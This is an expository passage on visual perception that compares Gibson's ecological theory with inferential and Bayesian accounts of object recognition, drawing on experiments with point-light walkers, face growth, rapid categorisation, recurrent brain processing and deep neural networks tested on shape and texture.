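If a Bayesian model fits people's judgements, those judgements vary with noise and with the regularities of the world roughly as an ideal reasoner's would. This is a substantial finding, especially if the model predicts an illusion nobody had looked for, as with outward motion at the edge of the view. The model also shows how a bias that causes errors in the laboratory can reduce errors overall.

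The model's fit to the judgements does not identify the process that produces them. Weiss and colleagues say that their model does not specify how the brain carries out the calculation. A network could multiply patterns of activity, divide by a constant, or store a response for each kind of image, and each method could produce the same answers over the range tested. Only some of these methods would involve a separate prior, and none would have to involve a belief.

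Weiss and colleagues suggested measuring several motion illusions in the same people. If each person has one value of k, those who see faint stripes as especially slow should also see faint plaids (patterns of two overlapping sets of stripes) drift especially far off course. According to Seriès and Seitz, several laboratories have since begun to estimate people's priors from one task and use them to predict performance on another. Successful predictions would be evidence for a reusable prior rather than a different bias for each task.

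## Experiments on recognising objects, people and pictures

Most of the evidence for Warren's theory concerns where things are and what someone can do around them. People can walk through a gap or pick the heavier of two balls without recognising anything. Gibson's followers disagree about whether their theory should explain recognition.

### Affordances without classes

In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book, Gibson argued that people can see what a thing is good for without deciding what kind of thing it is. He wrote that a stone that fits the hand can serve as a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or a pendulum bob, and that "the arbitrary names by which they are called do not count for perception". He cited Ludwig Wittgenstein's point that things with the same name may share no single feature, only a family resemblance. If so, researchers do not need to find an optical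 variable that all shoes share.

This works well for seats. Whether people call it a bench or a ledge, a surface affords sitting if it is level, flat, rigid, large enough and about as high as the viewer's knee. Light could plausibly specify all of those properties. This works less well for Gibson's own example of a postbox, which affords posting letters only where there is a postal system. Gibson writes that "this fact is perceived when the postbox is identified as such", so the person has to recognise the box before seeing what it affords. He adds that everyone over the age of six knows what a postbox is for and where the nearest one is, which sounds like stored knowledge.

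Turvey and colleagues were more explicit about the limits of the ecological approach in their 1981 reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. They said the inferential theory naturally leads to questions about how someone sees a shape as a man, as the Lone Ranger (the masked hero of American westerns) or as Tonto's best friend. They did not think these questions made a coherent set of problems for the ecological approach, which studies what light can specify. They were right about the last case, since the light from the Lone Ranger is the same whether or not the viewer has heard of Tonto. But the light from a man differs from the light from a tree, and many animals have to tell the two apart.

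Leaving recognition out of the theory narrows it without answering whether visual information is sufficient for recognition. Warren's hypothesis covers every property that animals can perceive, and people can tell their friends from strangers by looking. Either this is perception, and there should be information for it, or the theory covers much less of seeing than its supporters usually suggest.

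Withagen and Chemero, who had argued that directness comes in degrees, took the boxed passage to mean that Gibson's theory could not account for classification. They proposed a looser notion of information under which classifying would be direct too. Under this notion, imperfect regularities count as information, so the light no longer guarantees that the perceiver is right, as the unopened beer can showed. *An Affordance-Based Approach to the Origins of Concepts* also tries to extend the theory, by tracing concepts back to affordances.

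The rival theory has no general account of recognition either. Egan describes the usual view that the visual system compares what is in front of it with a catalogue of object types in long-term memory. Comparing whole stored views does not explain how people recognise things from new angles. Breaking objects into simple parts fails for the many objects that have no obvious parts, and mentally undoing an object's rotation is hardly feasible for a crumpled newspaper. But Egan also points out that, for most types of object, nobody has found a property of the image that all recognisable views share. Researchers have had more success finding such properties for bodies in motion.

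### A walker made of lights

In 1973 the Swedish psychologist Gunnar Johansson published experiments in which he put about a dozen small lights or reflecting patches on an actor's main joints and filmed so that only these bright spots showed. A single frame looked like scattered dots, but when the actor walked, viewers immediately saw a person walking. In a later experiment, a fifth of a second of film was enough.

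Geometry partly explains this. Ullman's theorem requires four points on one rigid object, but a forearm or a shin has only two lights, one at each end. In 1982 Donald Hoffman and Bruce Flinchbaugh showed that two points are enough if the limb also swings in a single plane. With one end of the limb as the origin, the three unknowns are the depths of the other end in three views. The limb's length stays the same, which gives two equations, and the three positions lie in one plane with the origin, which gives a third. Unlike a single frame, the three views therefore determine the limb's length and slant, apart from a reversal in depth.

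Viewers can also sometimes recognise who is walking. James Cutting and Lynn Kozlowski filmed six friends in 1977 and later asked them to identify one another from the lights. They were right 38 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent by guessing, but people recognise friends far better than this in daylight. The lights did not show faces, clothes or hair, so the experiment does not show how much gait contributes when everything is visible.

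Viewers could often tell men from women too, and Cutting and colleagues proposed a variable for this. Lines drawn from each shoulder to the opposite hip cross at a fraction s/(s + h) of the way down the trunk, where s is the width of the shoulders and h is the width of the hips. With shoulders of 40 cm and hips of 36 cm, the fraction is 0.53, and with both at 36 cm it is 0.50. The ratio does not depend on the walker's distance, so it is a higher-order variable of the kind Gibson had in mind. In 1994 George Mather and Linda Murdoch made artificial walkers in which the proportions of the trunk suggested one sex and the sideways sway of the shoulders and hips suggested the other. Viewers mostly relied on the sway, so, as with colliding balls, a plausible variable turned out not to be the main one people used.

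Turning the film upside down makes a walker much harder to recognise, although the distances between the dots stay the same. So people do not rely only on a general ability to find rigid rods among moving dots. An ecological theorist can say that vision is tuned to bodies moving under gravity and that nothing in the niche moves like an inverted walker, while an inferential theorist can say that viewers have stored a model of upright walking. Some of this tuning is inborn in at least one species. Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues found in 2005 that chicks with no visual experience preferred to approach dots that moved like an animal. But the chicks were as ready to approach a walking cat as a walking hen, so they hatched with a rough detector of animals and not a way of recognising their mother.

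### Seeing how heavy a box is

Runeson and Frykholm applied their idea that motion can reveal hidden properties such as mass to people lifting boxes. A lifter's motion could be expected to reveal the box's mass because someone holding a box in front of the body has to lean back to stay balanced. If the person's mass is M, the box's mass is m, and the box is a distance x in front of the middle of the feet, the person's centre of mass has to move back by about mx/M to keep the combined weight over that point. A 70 kg person holding a 14 kg box 40 cm in front has to move it back about 8 cm. With an empty box, the same lean would leave the person's weight well back towards the heels.

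Viewers who saw only lights on the joints of a person lifting a box judged the box's weight well. In 1983 Runeson and Frykholm reported that when actors pretended a box was heavier than it was, viewers could see both the real weight and the weight the actors were trying to suggest. Viewers could also judge how far an actor had thrown a sandbag that was invisible in the film.

These results are impressive because people often say that we must infer effort and pretence. But they don't show that viewers detect the mass ratio itself. Antonia Hamilton and colleagues reported in 2007 that people who judged the weight of a lifted box relied heavily on how long the lift lasted, a simpler and less reliable sign. An actor who lifts a light box slowly should therefore deceive some viewers.

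### How a face grows

People can recognise someone they have not seen for years, although almost every measurement of the face may have changed. John Pittenger and Robert Shaw looked for a regularity in the change itself. A child's head does not just get bigger, since the jaw and face grow more than the top of the skull. A later version of their formula describes this with a single number, k. Measure the distance R from the centre of the head to a point on the profile, and the angle θ between that line and the line straight up. Growth changes the distance to

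R′ = R × [1 + k(1 − cos θ)].

If k is 0.1, the crown does not move, a point straight ahead moves out by 10 per cent, and a point near the chin, at 135 degrees, moves out by 17 per cent.

In 1975 Pittenger and Shaw applied different amounts of an earlier form of this transformation to the outline of a head and asked people to compare the ages of the results. About 91 per cent of the judgements matched the prediction from the transformation. With Leonard Mark, they later found that it also made drawings of dogs, birds and Volkswagen Beetles look older. Cars don't grow, so people were responding to the pattern where the property was absent, as they did with the fish and the metal sphere.

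A rule for ageing could also help identify a person. If the formula is right and two profiles belong to the same person at different ages, dividing the growth at each angle by 1 − cos θ gives the same k at every angle. Two unrelated profiles would hardly ever pass this test. But the test requires both profiles, and at a school reunion the light reaching the viewer contains only the older one, so the viewer must have kept something from the earlier meeting.

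This is a problem for one of Gibson's strongest claims, which William Mace's chapter in *Approaches to Cognition* lists as "no form of memory, schemata, or other cognitive structure contributes to perception". Mace contrasts Gibson's kind of information with the lamp in a Boston church tower that signalled to Paul Revere which way British troops were coming. The lamp was informative only to people who knew the agreed code. The shape of a friend's face depends lawfully on the friend's bones and skin, not on a code. Even so, a stranger who sees the same face in the same light can't tell whose it is. An ecological theorist can say that meeting the friend tuned the viewer's visual system to that face without storing a picture. That reasonably describes what happens, but a tuning to one person that lasts for thirty years is a kind of memory.

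### How far an object must turn

In experiments, people often misjudge how deep an object is compared with its width, even though the light around a moving observer contains information about shape, which ought to help with recognition. James Todd and Farley Norman (2003) tested this with several tasks, including adjusting an object's depth to match its width, and found large errors that varied between people and changed with viewing distance. They concluded that people do not perceive true proportions accurately.

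Geoffrey Bingham and Mats Lind suspected that most such experiments had shown people too small a range of viewing angles. Leaning the head or using both eyes gives views that differ by no more than about 10 degrees. In 2008 they asked people to reach for upright cylinders with an elliptical cross-section, and used the reaches to measure how deep and how wide the cylinders looked. Small changes of angle again led to errors. When the cylinder turned smoothly through 90 degrees, people perceived its proportions correctly. A turn of 45 degrees was also enough, but 30 degrees was not.

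Large turns help because they make differences in depth easier to see. Seen from far away, an elliptical cylinder of width w and depth d that has turned through an angle φ has an apparent width of √(w² cos² φ + d² sin² φ). If two cylinders are both 10 cm wide, but one is 8 cm deep and the other 7 cm, their apparent widths after a turn of 10 degrees are 9.95 and 9.92 cm, which an eye could hardly tell apart. After 45 degrees, they are 9.06 and 8.63 cm.

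Bingham and Lind also found that two separate views 90 degrees apart were not enough. Geometry again suggests a reason. A cylinder that looks 10 cm wide in one view and 8 cm wide in the next may be 8 cm deep and have turned through 90 degrees, or 7.2 cm deep and have turned through 60. Seeing the cylinder turn smoothly shows how far it has turned.

This result supports Warren's advice to look for better information when people seem to perceive something badly. It is less informative about recognition. A person has to walk about 80 cm around a mug 1 m away to change their viewing angle by 45 degrees, and people recognise mugs without doing so. They probably don't need to know the mug's exact proportions. *Unsupervised invariance learning of transformation sequences in a model of object recognition* distinguishes such quantities from qualitative properties that stay the same through most changes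 of viewpoint, such as whether an edge is straight or curved and whether a surface bulges out or in.

These qualitative properties have only rare exceptions. For example, a hoop looks like a straight line only when the eye lies in its plane. Fewer than 2 per cent of random viewing directions come within 1 degree of that plane, and a small head movement would reveal the curve. An image can therefore be very informative about some features of shape but almost useless for others.

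### What a picture keeps

A still picture lacks the information that motion provides, but people recognise things in pictures easily. If they had to learn to read pictures as they learn to read words, recognising pictures would be a special skill with little bearing on ordinary seeing. Julian Hochberg, Gibson's opponent at Cornell, and Virginia Brooks tested whether such learning is necessary by studying one child. Until the child was 19 months old, they kept pictures out of sight as far as they could and taught names only with toys and real objects. The child caught occasional glimpses of pictures, but nobody named what was in them. In 1962 they reported that the child could name most of the familiar objects in a set of line drawings and photographs. They had shown the drawings before the photographs, so the photographs could not have taught the child to understand the drawings.

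One child is a small sample, but the result makes it very unlikely that people have to learn the link between each picture and the thing it shows. It does not show that children understand what a picture is. In 1998 Judy DeLoache and colleagues reported that nine-month-old babies in the United States and Ivory Coast tried to pick up the objects shown in colour photographs.

Gibson thought that a picture keeps some of the structure in the optic array that stays the same as an observer moves around a scene. On this view, a line drawing works because it preserves the relevant relations, even though the light from it is nothing like the light from the scene. T. A. Ryan and Carol Schwartz found in 1956 that people needed a shorter exposure to make out the position of a hand's fingers in a cartoon than in a photograph. Gibson's account fits that result better than a theory that pictures work by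 copying the light point for point.

Gibson never specified the structure that a dog, a photograph of a dog and a drawing of a dog have in common. Until someone does, his account of recognising pictures is open to Fodor and Pylyshyn's charge that such properties are too easy to invent. The Hochberg and Brooks result fits both theories, because a child who has learned what shoes look like could recognise a drawing of one by detecting shared structure or by comparing the drawing with something in memory.

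### Same light, different object

In 1961 B. R. Bugelski and Delia Alampay showed people a drawing that can be seen as either a rat or a man with glasses. Those who had just looked at drawings of animals usually saw the rat. Gibson argued that ambiguous figures contain information for two things at once. This explains why people can see either one, but not why someone sees the rat at a given moment, which must depend on something in the viewer.

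A simple circuit could switch between the two appearances of the rat-man figure without inference. Suppose that one group of cells responds to the rat and another to the man, that each group suppresses the other, and that cells fatigue as they fire. The more active group would dominate for a while and then weaken, allowing the other to take over. Recently used cells may also have an initial advantage. Such a circuit would not weigh evidence for either appearance, but what the viewer sees would still depend on the state of the cells as well as on the light.

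Mooney images, named after the psychologist Craig Mooney, are harder to explain with recent activity alone. They are photographs in which every part has been made either black or white. Some look like meaningless blots until the viewer sees the original photograph. The object is then obvious, often for a long time afterwards, although the light from the image has not changed. A Gibsonian can say that the viewer has learned where to look and which relations to pick up, and an inferential theorist can say that the viewer now has the right hypothesis. Both explanations require that seeing the photograph had a lasting effect on the viewer.

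The setting can also affect how accurately people name objects. In 1975, Stephen Palmer showed people a scene, such as a kitchen, and then briefly flashed a picture of an object. They named a loaf of bread more accurately after the kitchen than after an unsuitable scene, and sometimes mistook an object for one of similar shape that suited the scene. These errors seem to come from prior expectations. But in 1998, Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson found that the advantage disappeared when they designed the task so that guessing from the scene would not help. In some experiments, then, the setting may affect people's answers more than their perception.

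Evidence about how we perceive partly hidden objects comes from brain recordings as well as from people's reports. Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024), in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, review recordings in which cells early in the monkey visual system responded to the hidden part of a shape, usually a little later than to a visible one. These cells were responding to something not shown by the light reaching the eye at that moment. Their activity follows simple rules, such as continuing a line or completing a symmetrical shape, even when the result conflicts with what the viewer knows, as with the absurdly long horse. Sideways connections between cells that detect edges could produce this activity. If so, the regularities of the world have shaped the wiring, but the response need not depend on knowledge about horses.

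A chair under a dust sheet is a more extreme case, because none of the visible surfaces belong to the chair. People still see what the object is, its rough size and which way it faces. Peters and colleagues describe a possible explanation in which the visual system has a model of how cloth hangs and works backwards from the folds. An ecological theorist could correctly point out that the folds carry information about the chair, since the chair shapes the cloth and the cloth shapes the light. But more than one object can produce the same folds, and nobody has yet found the variable that would identify a chair through a sheet.

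### Recognition at a glance

If recognition depended on forming and testing hypotheses one after another, it should take time. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system* (1996), Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot measured how long it takes. They showed people new photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked them to respond only if they saw an animal. People were right 94 per cent of the time, with a typical reaction time of 445 milliseconds. They spent most of that time preparing and making the movement to respond. Electrodes on the scalp recorded different brain activity for photographs with and without animals after only 150 milliseconds.

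If signals pass through about ten stages from the eye to the areas that respond to objects, each stage has about 15 milliseconds. A cell can fire only once or twice in that time, which leaves little time for signals to go back and forth between stages. When Holle Kirchner and Thorpe later showed people two photographs side by side, their eyes began to move towards the one with an animal in as little as 120 milliseconds.

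In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained people on the same photographs for three weeks and found that they categorised these no faster than completely new scenes. Memory of particular pictures therefore can't explain the speed. The exact figure of 150 milliseconds is less certain. Jeffrey Johnson and Bruno Olshausen argued in 2003 that the earliest difference came from simple features of the photographs, and that the signal connected with recognition arrived later and at more variable times.

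This speed fits poorly with Gregory's comparison of perception to a scientist testing theories, but it does not rule out prior knowledge, because a brain could have built that knowledge into its connections beforehand. Peters and colleagues add that most of these experiments used clear pictures, for which a Bayesian observer would hardly need the prior, as with the disc and the ellipse once the data became strong. The experiments also fit poorly with Gibson's account, because people can recognise an animal in a photograph shown for a fiftieth of a second, when they have no time to move, look again or explore.

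### What the brain does next

Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, found hundreds of images that people and monkeys recognised better than artificial networks in which signals travel only forwards. They compared these with control images that the animals recognised just as well and the networks could also recognise. Activity in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last main stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects, became sufficient to identify the object about 30 milliseconds later for the first set than for the controls.

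The forward-only networks predicted about half of the variation in the cells' responses across images at the start of the response, but less than a fifth between 150 and 200 milliseconds. Kar and colleagues concluded that the hard images require recurrent processing, in which signals travel sideways within an area or back from later areas to earlier ones. They chose the hard images because the networks failed on them, so the poor match is not surprising. The delay is better evidence of recurrent processing, since the monkeys did equally well on both sets.

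Some of the returning signals may come from outside the visual areas. *Towards a more general understanding of the algorithmic utility of recurrent connections* describes an experiment in which Kar and James DiCarlo switched off part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The monkeys became much worse at recognising the images that took longer to resolve but hardly worse at the others.

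Recurrent processing also affects easy pictures. Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, showed people 24 photographs of everyday objects. A rapidly changing pattern followed each photograph after 17 or 600 milliseconds. The early pattern should interrupt recurrent activity but let the first wave of signals pass. When choosing between two answers, people were still right 79 per cent of the time with the early pattern, and 88 per cent with the late one.

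Xie and colleagues then tried to identify which object a person had seen from their brain activity. For the first tenth of a second, they were about equally accurate in both conditions, which supports the assumption that the first wave got through. After that, they were more accurate in the late-pattern condition. A program trained to identify objects from activity in one condition did much worse in the other, so recurrent signals had changed the form of the activity as well as its strength. In an area that responds to objects, the activity began to reflect more complex features.

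So the first wave is enough for much recognition, and later signals improve it, especially when the picture is hard. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* points out that every forward connection in the visual pathway runs alongside at least one that goes sideways or back, so later signals have plenty of routes. Ullman was right, then, that recognition breaks down into stages. But the direction of a backward signal does not show whether it carries a prediction, directs attention, or just helps to clean up a noisy response.

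### Two ways to build a recogniser

Peters and colleagues include supporters of both main theories of how the brain recognises things. A *discriminative* model maps images directly to whatever the perceiver needs to know, such as the kind of object. In Bayesian terms, it estimates the posterior without separately representing the prior or the likelihood. A *generative* model represents both and works backwards from them. Peters and colleagues associate the discriminative view with Gibson's direct perception and the generative view with Helmholtz. The match with Gibson is loose, because he was critical of both internal representations and still images. But a discriminative model is close to what Warren means by a tuned network.

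Both kinds of model can be recurrent and fast, and they can even be identical. Suppose that the true lengths of some objects vary around an average with a variance of 4, and that measurement adds noise with a variance of 1. A Bayesian who knows these figures should estimate that an object differs from the average by 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, of the measured difference. A system that is not given the variances, but learns from many examples to make its errors small, will also end up multiplying by 0.8. The multiplication alone therefore doesn't show whether a system calculated the factor from the variances or learned it from examples.

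The difference appears when the world changes, as in the earlier test for a reusable prior. If the objects become more alike and their variance falls to 1, the correct factor becomes 0.5. Only a system that represents the variance separately can adjust every judgement that depends on it by changing that one number.

Mental images show that the brain can generate visual activity without light, but not that it uses this ability to see. People with aphantasia report no mental images but see normally, which suggests that seeing does not require conscious images. The brain could still use a generative model without producing conscious images.

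Activity in the dark offers a more specific test. In a well-adjusted generative model, the average conclusion should equal the prior. In the ellipse example, the outline appeared 14 per cent of the time and gave a probability of 0.57 for a disc. The other 86 per cent of images would give 0.84 on average. The overall average is 0.14 × 0.57 + 0.86 × 0.84, or about 0.8, which is the prior for discs. If cells represent the model's conclusions, they should represent the prior when there is no image, so their activity in darkness should resemble their average activity during normal seeing. Pietro Berkes and colleagues found in 2011 that the two grew more alike as young ferrets gained visual experience, until they were statistically indistinguishable. Noise in a discriminative network would also have some structure, but nobody has shown that it would grow to match the network's average activity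 during seeing.

Peters and colleagues want to compare both kinds of model, and mixtures of them, on the same tasks that people and animals perform. The scenes should be natural enough for a fair test but computer-generated, so that researchers can control their contents exactly and introduce conditions new to both the models and the viewers. Ilker Yildirim and colleagues published one such comparison in 2023, using objects under cloth. A mixed model, which extracted features discriminatively and then compared them with a simulation of draped objects, matched people's judgements better than either kind alone.

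A stricter test would use an unusual cloth, perhaps one that stretches in only one direction. Viewers could watch it fall over a single object and then try to recognise others beneath it. Viewers with a separate model of cloth should improve at once with objects they have never seen covered, whereas those who have learned only which folds go with which objects should need practice with each. Peters and colleagues warn that behaviour alone may not be enough to identify the process, since a sufficiently flexible discriminative system might also generalise. They recommend recording from at least two visual areas at once, quickly enough to follow the signals between them. Such recordings could falsify a generative account that predicts what the later area will send back and when.

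## What networks trained on still images show

The best-tested discriminative models of recognition are artificial neural networks trained on photographs. They learn under conditions that Gibson thought poor, because nothing in a photograph moves and the network cannot move around the objects. If they can still recognise objects, light may carry more information about objects than the standard argument from ambiguous images suggests.

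### From pixels to names

A network receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the numbers from one small patch by its connection strengths, called weights, and adds the results. A typical unit passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so if one unit responds to vertical edges on the left of the image, other units respond to them everywhere else. Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it. In a feedforward network, signals never return to an earlier layer.

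The last layer has one unit for each category, and each unit outputs a score. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose there are only two categories, and a photograph of a dog produces a score of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The probabilities are then 0.73 for "cat" and 0.27 for "dog". The training program measures the error as −ln(0.27), or about 1.3. The error would be zero if "dog" had a probability of 1.

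The program then uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to the error. For example, if a unit with an output of 0.5 connects to the "dog" unit, raising the connection's weight reduces the error at a rate of 0.73 × 0.5, or about 0.37. With a step size of 0.1, the program raises the weight by 0.037. It adjusts every weight this way, working backwards through the layers, and then moves on to more photographs. When training ends, researchers fix the weights and test the network on photographs that were not used in training.

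In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) date the method's breakthrough to 2012. A network called AlexNet learned from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. When it was tested on 50,000 new photographs, the right label was missing from its five best guesses 16.4 per cent of the time, compared with 25.8 per cent for the winner of the previous year's ImageNet contest. By 2023, the best networks had an error rate below 1 per cent on this measure.

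Self-supervised networks first learn from images without labels. In one common method, the program makes two altered copies of a photograph, for example by cropping and blurring it, and adjusts the network's weights so that both copies produce similar outputs. Other steps stop the network from giving every photograph the same output. After this training, researchers can add a final layer and train only that layer on labelled photographs. DINOv2, a widely used family of self-supervised networks, learned from 142 million images.

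Image-text training uses captioned photographs. One network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each caption. Training makes the two lists similar when the photograph and caption belong together and different when they don't. To name the object in a picture, a program compares the picture's list with the lists for several phrases, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the phrase whose list is closest. The captions supply a kind of label, although nobody has chosen a fixed set of categories.

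### The case for Gibson

Wichmann and Geirhos suggest in a footnote that Gibson might have appreciated networks as proofs of principle, because networks have obtained more information from images or videos alone than some vision scientists had presumed. In one of their examples, networks trained without labels learned to separate how glossy a surface looks from other aspects of the image, although nobody had given them prior knowledge or a model of how surfaces reflect light.

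Camouflage is a harder test, because evolution has shaped the animals' appearance to hide what they are. Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization*, trained AlexNet to sort photographs of animals into 15 kinds. After training only on clearly visible animals, it correctly classified 83 per cent of new clear photographs and 52 per cent of camouflaged ones. Further training on camouflaged animals raised its accuracy on them to 65 per cent. Random guessing would be right about 7 per cent of the time, so the photographs of camouflaged animals still contained a good deal of information.

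Rustom and colleagues call their results a bridge between Gibson's approach and theories of information processing. They argue that the environment shapes recognition, whatever organism or machine does the recognising. Their evidence that this holds across organisms and machines is thin. They expected a network's response to an animal to weaken steadily as its image became less typical of its kind, as responses do in people and other animals. This did not happen when they took the average of each kind as typical, and they found the pattern only after searching for the reference point that produced it. They also used only one network design, so they could not show that design doesn't matter.

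An inferential theorist can object that training built priors into the weights of networks trained on photographs. Warren's 2021 paper does not discuss such networks, but the same objection applies to its ball-catching network.

### What the weights store

Networks can store a lot of information. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on about a million images of random noise, similar to television static, each with one of 1,000 labels assigned at random. The networks learned the labels. Since nothing in the noise determined which label an image had, the networks had to store that information in their weights. Each label takes about 10 bits to record, so a million labels take about 10 million bits.

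Success on the training photographs is therefore no evidence about what information light carries. For any set of different images, some function assigns each one its label, even if the labels are nonsense. Success on new photographs is much better evidence, because memorizing images of static would not help a network label new ones. When a network labels new photographs correctly, those photographs must contain information about their labels.

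The network can use that information only because its weights reflect regularities in the training set. Some of these are common to photographs in general, such as which objects appear where. Bowers and colleagues mention networks that failed to identify an elephant in a living room. An inferential theorist can call this bias a low prior for elephants indoors, while a follower of Warren can call it tuning.

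Bowers and colleagues describe another experiment that helps to separate the two readings, because it tests whether a bias carries over to new images. Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues trained networks first on images in which only shape revealed the category, and then on unfamiliar figures that could be classified either by shape or by another feature, such as the colour of one segment. The networks relied on the other feature, even when the researchers kept 49 of the networks' 50 layers unchanged after the first stage. People relied on shape, and could not learn some of the other features. The networks had learned a response suited to one set of images, but not the reusable bias that a separate prior for shape would provide.

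The labels pose another difficulty for the Gibsonian argument because people invented them. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven ImageNet categories that count as lizards and five that count as cats. A zoologist or a toddler might group the same animals differently, though the light from them would be the same. Labels determine which differences between images matter in training. A network trained on them therefore shows that images carry enough information to distinguish categories people have already chosen, but not that light specifies what kind of thing something is.

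Self-supervised training weakens this objection, since the labels are used only at the end. But people still chose what to photograph, pointed the camera at it and usually put it near the middle of the frame. An animal has to choose what to look at and direct its eyes there without this help.

### Direct perception as a feedforward mapping

Some computer scientists have gone further and proposed that a network can perceive directly. *In Defense of the Direct Perception of Affordances* (Fouhey, Wang and Gupta, 2015) defines direct perception as a feedforward mapping from pixels to the desired output, written as y = f(x). Under this definition, the system may not calculate an intermediate result that its designers specified in advance and that people could immediately interpret, such as a depth map or a list of objects. It also may not reason about its own possible outputs, for example by adjusting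 one region's label to agree with its neighbours. The definition builds on Ullman's idea of a step that cannot usefully be broken down.

Fouhey and colleagues trained systems to mark where a person could sit, stand, lie or reach in a single photograph of a room. They made the training labels from photographs with depth measurements, using a program that divided each room into 10 cm cubes and checked where a human body would fit in each pose. Sitting, for example, required something solid under the pelvis and enough free space above and in front. After training, the systems needed only the photograph. They could do better than systems that first identified the objects or reconstructed the room, though Fouhey and colleagues say it is "genuinely not clear" that the direct approach is the right one.

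This distinction is useful for engineering, but Warren need not accept it as a definition of direct perception. The definition leaves out specification, which is central to Warren's theory. A feedforward network could label a surface as a seat because it has a pattern common on sofas, and the definition would still count this as direct. The definition also rules out feedback, which Warren has no obvious reason to forbid, since a process can involve feedback without reasoning from premises. A follower of Helmholtz could accept the whole definition and still say that the network draws its inferences in one pass.

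The system's affordances also differ from Gibson's. Its labels describe what one standard human body could do in a room, whereas the people in Warren and Whang's study judged gaps relative to their own shoulder width. A child and a tall adult who gave the network the same photograph would get the same answer. The network also receives only a single view, so it has none of the information that movement would provide.

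### Does texture outweigh shape?

If networks use the same information as people, they should make similar mistakes. Bowers and colleagues argued in 2023 that networks do not. At the time, networks were the best predictors of people's errors and brain activity on large sets of ordinary photographs. But shape, colour, texture and background usually go together in such photographs, so a network could predict people's answers well while relying on different features from the ones people use. Bowers and colleagues wanted experiments that vary one feature at a time, and thought that networks failed most of the existing ones.

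The best-known example is a 2019 study by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People who saw a cat with an elephant's skin called it a cat. People classified the images by shape about 95 per cent of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified them by texture on 70 to 80 per cent of trials.

Later work has weakened this result. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the combined pictures do not show both features clearly, and that people often disagreed about which texture they saw. The usual score also does not show how well a network uses either feature. A network that identifies 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80 per cent of shapes and 20 per cent of textures.

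Their replacement test uses 6,000 pictures of things that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, or mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Each picture isolates one feature as far as possible. A network's score on a picture is 1 divided by the rank it gives the right label among all its labels, so a right label ranked second scores 1/2. Its texture preference is its average texture score divided by the sum of its average texture and shape scores. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older test. All six versions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an image-text family, scored higher on shape than on texture. The new test measures how well a network can use each feature alone, but not which one it relies on when the two conflict.

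Other recent results are mixed. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested networks on a small set of pictures in which shape and texture conflicted. Standard networks still relied mostly on texture, but guidance from language during training shifted them towards shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that most of the networks it tested could use shape to separate an object from its background, whether they had learned from labels, captions or images alone. The claim that networks use only texture is therefore out of date, although some still rely on it more than people do.

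### Putting the parts together

Recognising a shape can mean recognising one part, such as a paw, or how all the parts fit together. In 2018, Nicholas Baker and colleagues found that networks could name some silhouettes. The networks did worse when the outlines were jagged, which disrupts local detail, than when the parts were rearranged, while people did worse with the rearranged parts.

Doshi and colleagues devised a stricter test in 2025. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network that only checks which pieces are present cannot tell the two pictures apart. The test had 72 such pairs, covering nine kinds of animal, and a network had to name both pictures in a pair correctly. Guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81.

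| Network | How it learned | ImageNet photographs named correctly | Pairs named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33, which uses only small regions | Labels | 61% | 4 of 72 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 76% | 17 of 72 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Captions | 75% | 56 of 72 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images alone, then labels for the final layer | 84% | 44 of 72 |

The last three are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and let the numbers for each patch influence those for every other patch. When Doshi and colleagues let patches in DINOv2 affect only their close neighbours, its score on the pairs fell sharply. When they let only distant patches affect one another, the score hardly changed. The best of the 86 networks they tested scored nearly as well as people, who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second.

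ViT-B/16 and SigLIP have a similar design and nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but one solved more than three times as many pairs as the other. Their training methods probably explain part of the gap, although the two networks also learned from different collections of pictures. Training intended to make networks rely more on shape had little effect on this test. Results from DINOv2, which learned without category names, also partly answer the objection about labels. The versions that did well on the pairs produced similar outputs for two pictures of the same kind of animal, even when the pictures were made of different pieces.

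Biscione, Montero and colleagues, including Bowers, report less favourable results in *MindSet* (2026). They tested 15 networks on nine classic psychological experiments. Like people, the networks treated partly hidden shapes much as if they were complete. They were also more sensitive to changes in properties that survive a change of viewpoint, such as whether a line is straight, than to changes of degree. But they were not especially sensitive to relations between parts, such as whether one line joins another above or below its middle, which people notice easily. Three tests required recognising altered pictures by shape, including drawings made of dots. People are right over 90 per cent of the time on these tests, and the networks fell well short, even though the correct answer only had to be among their five best guesses.

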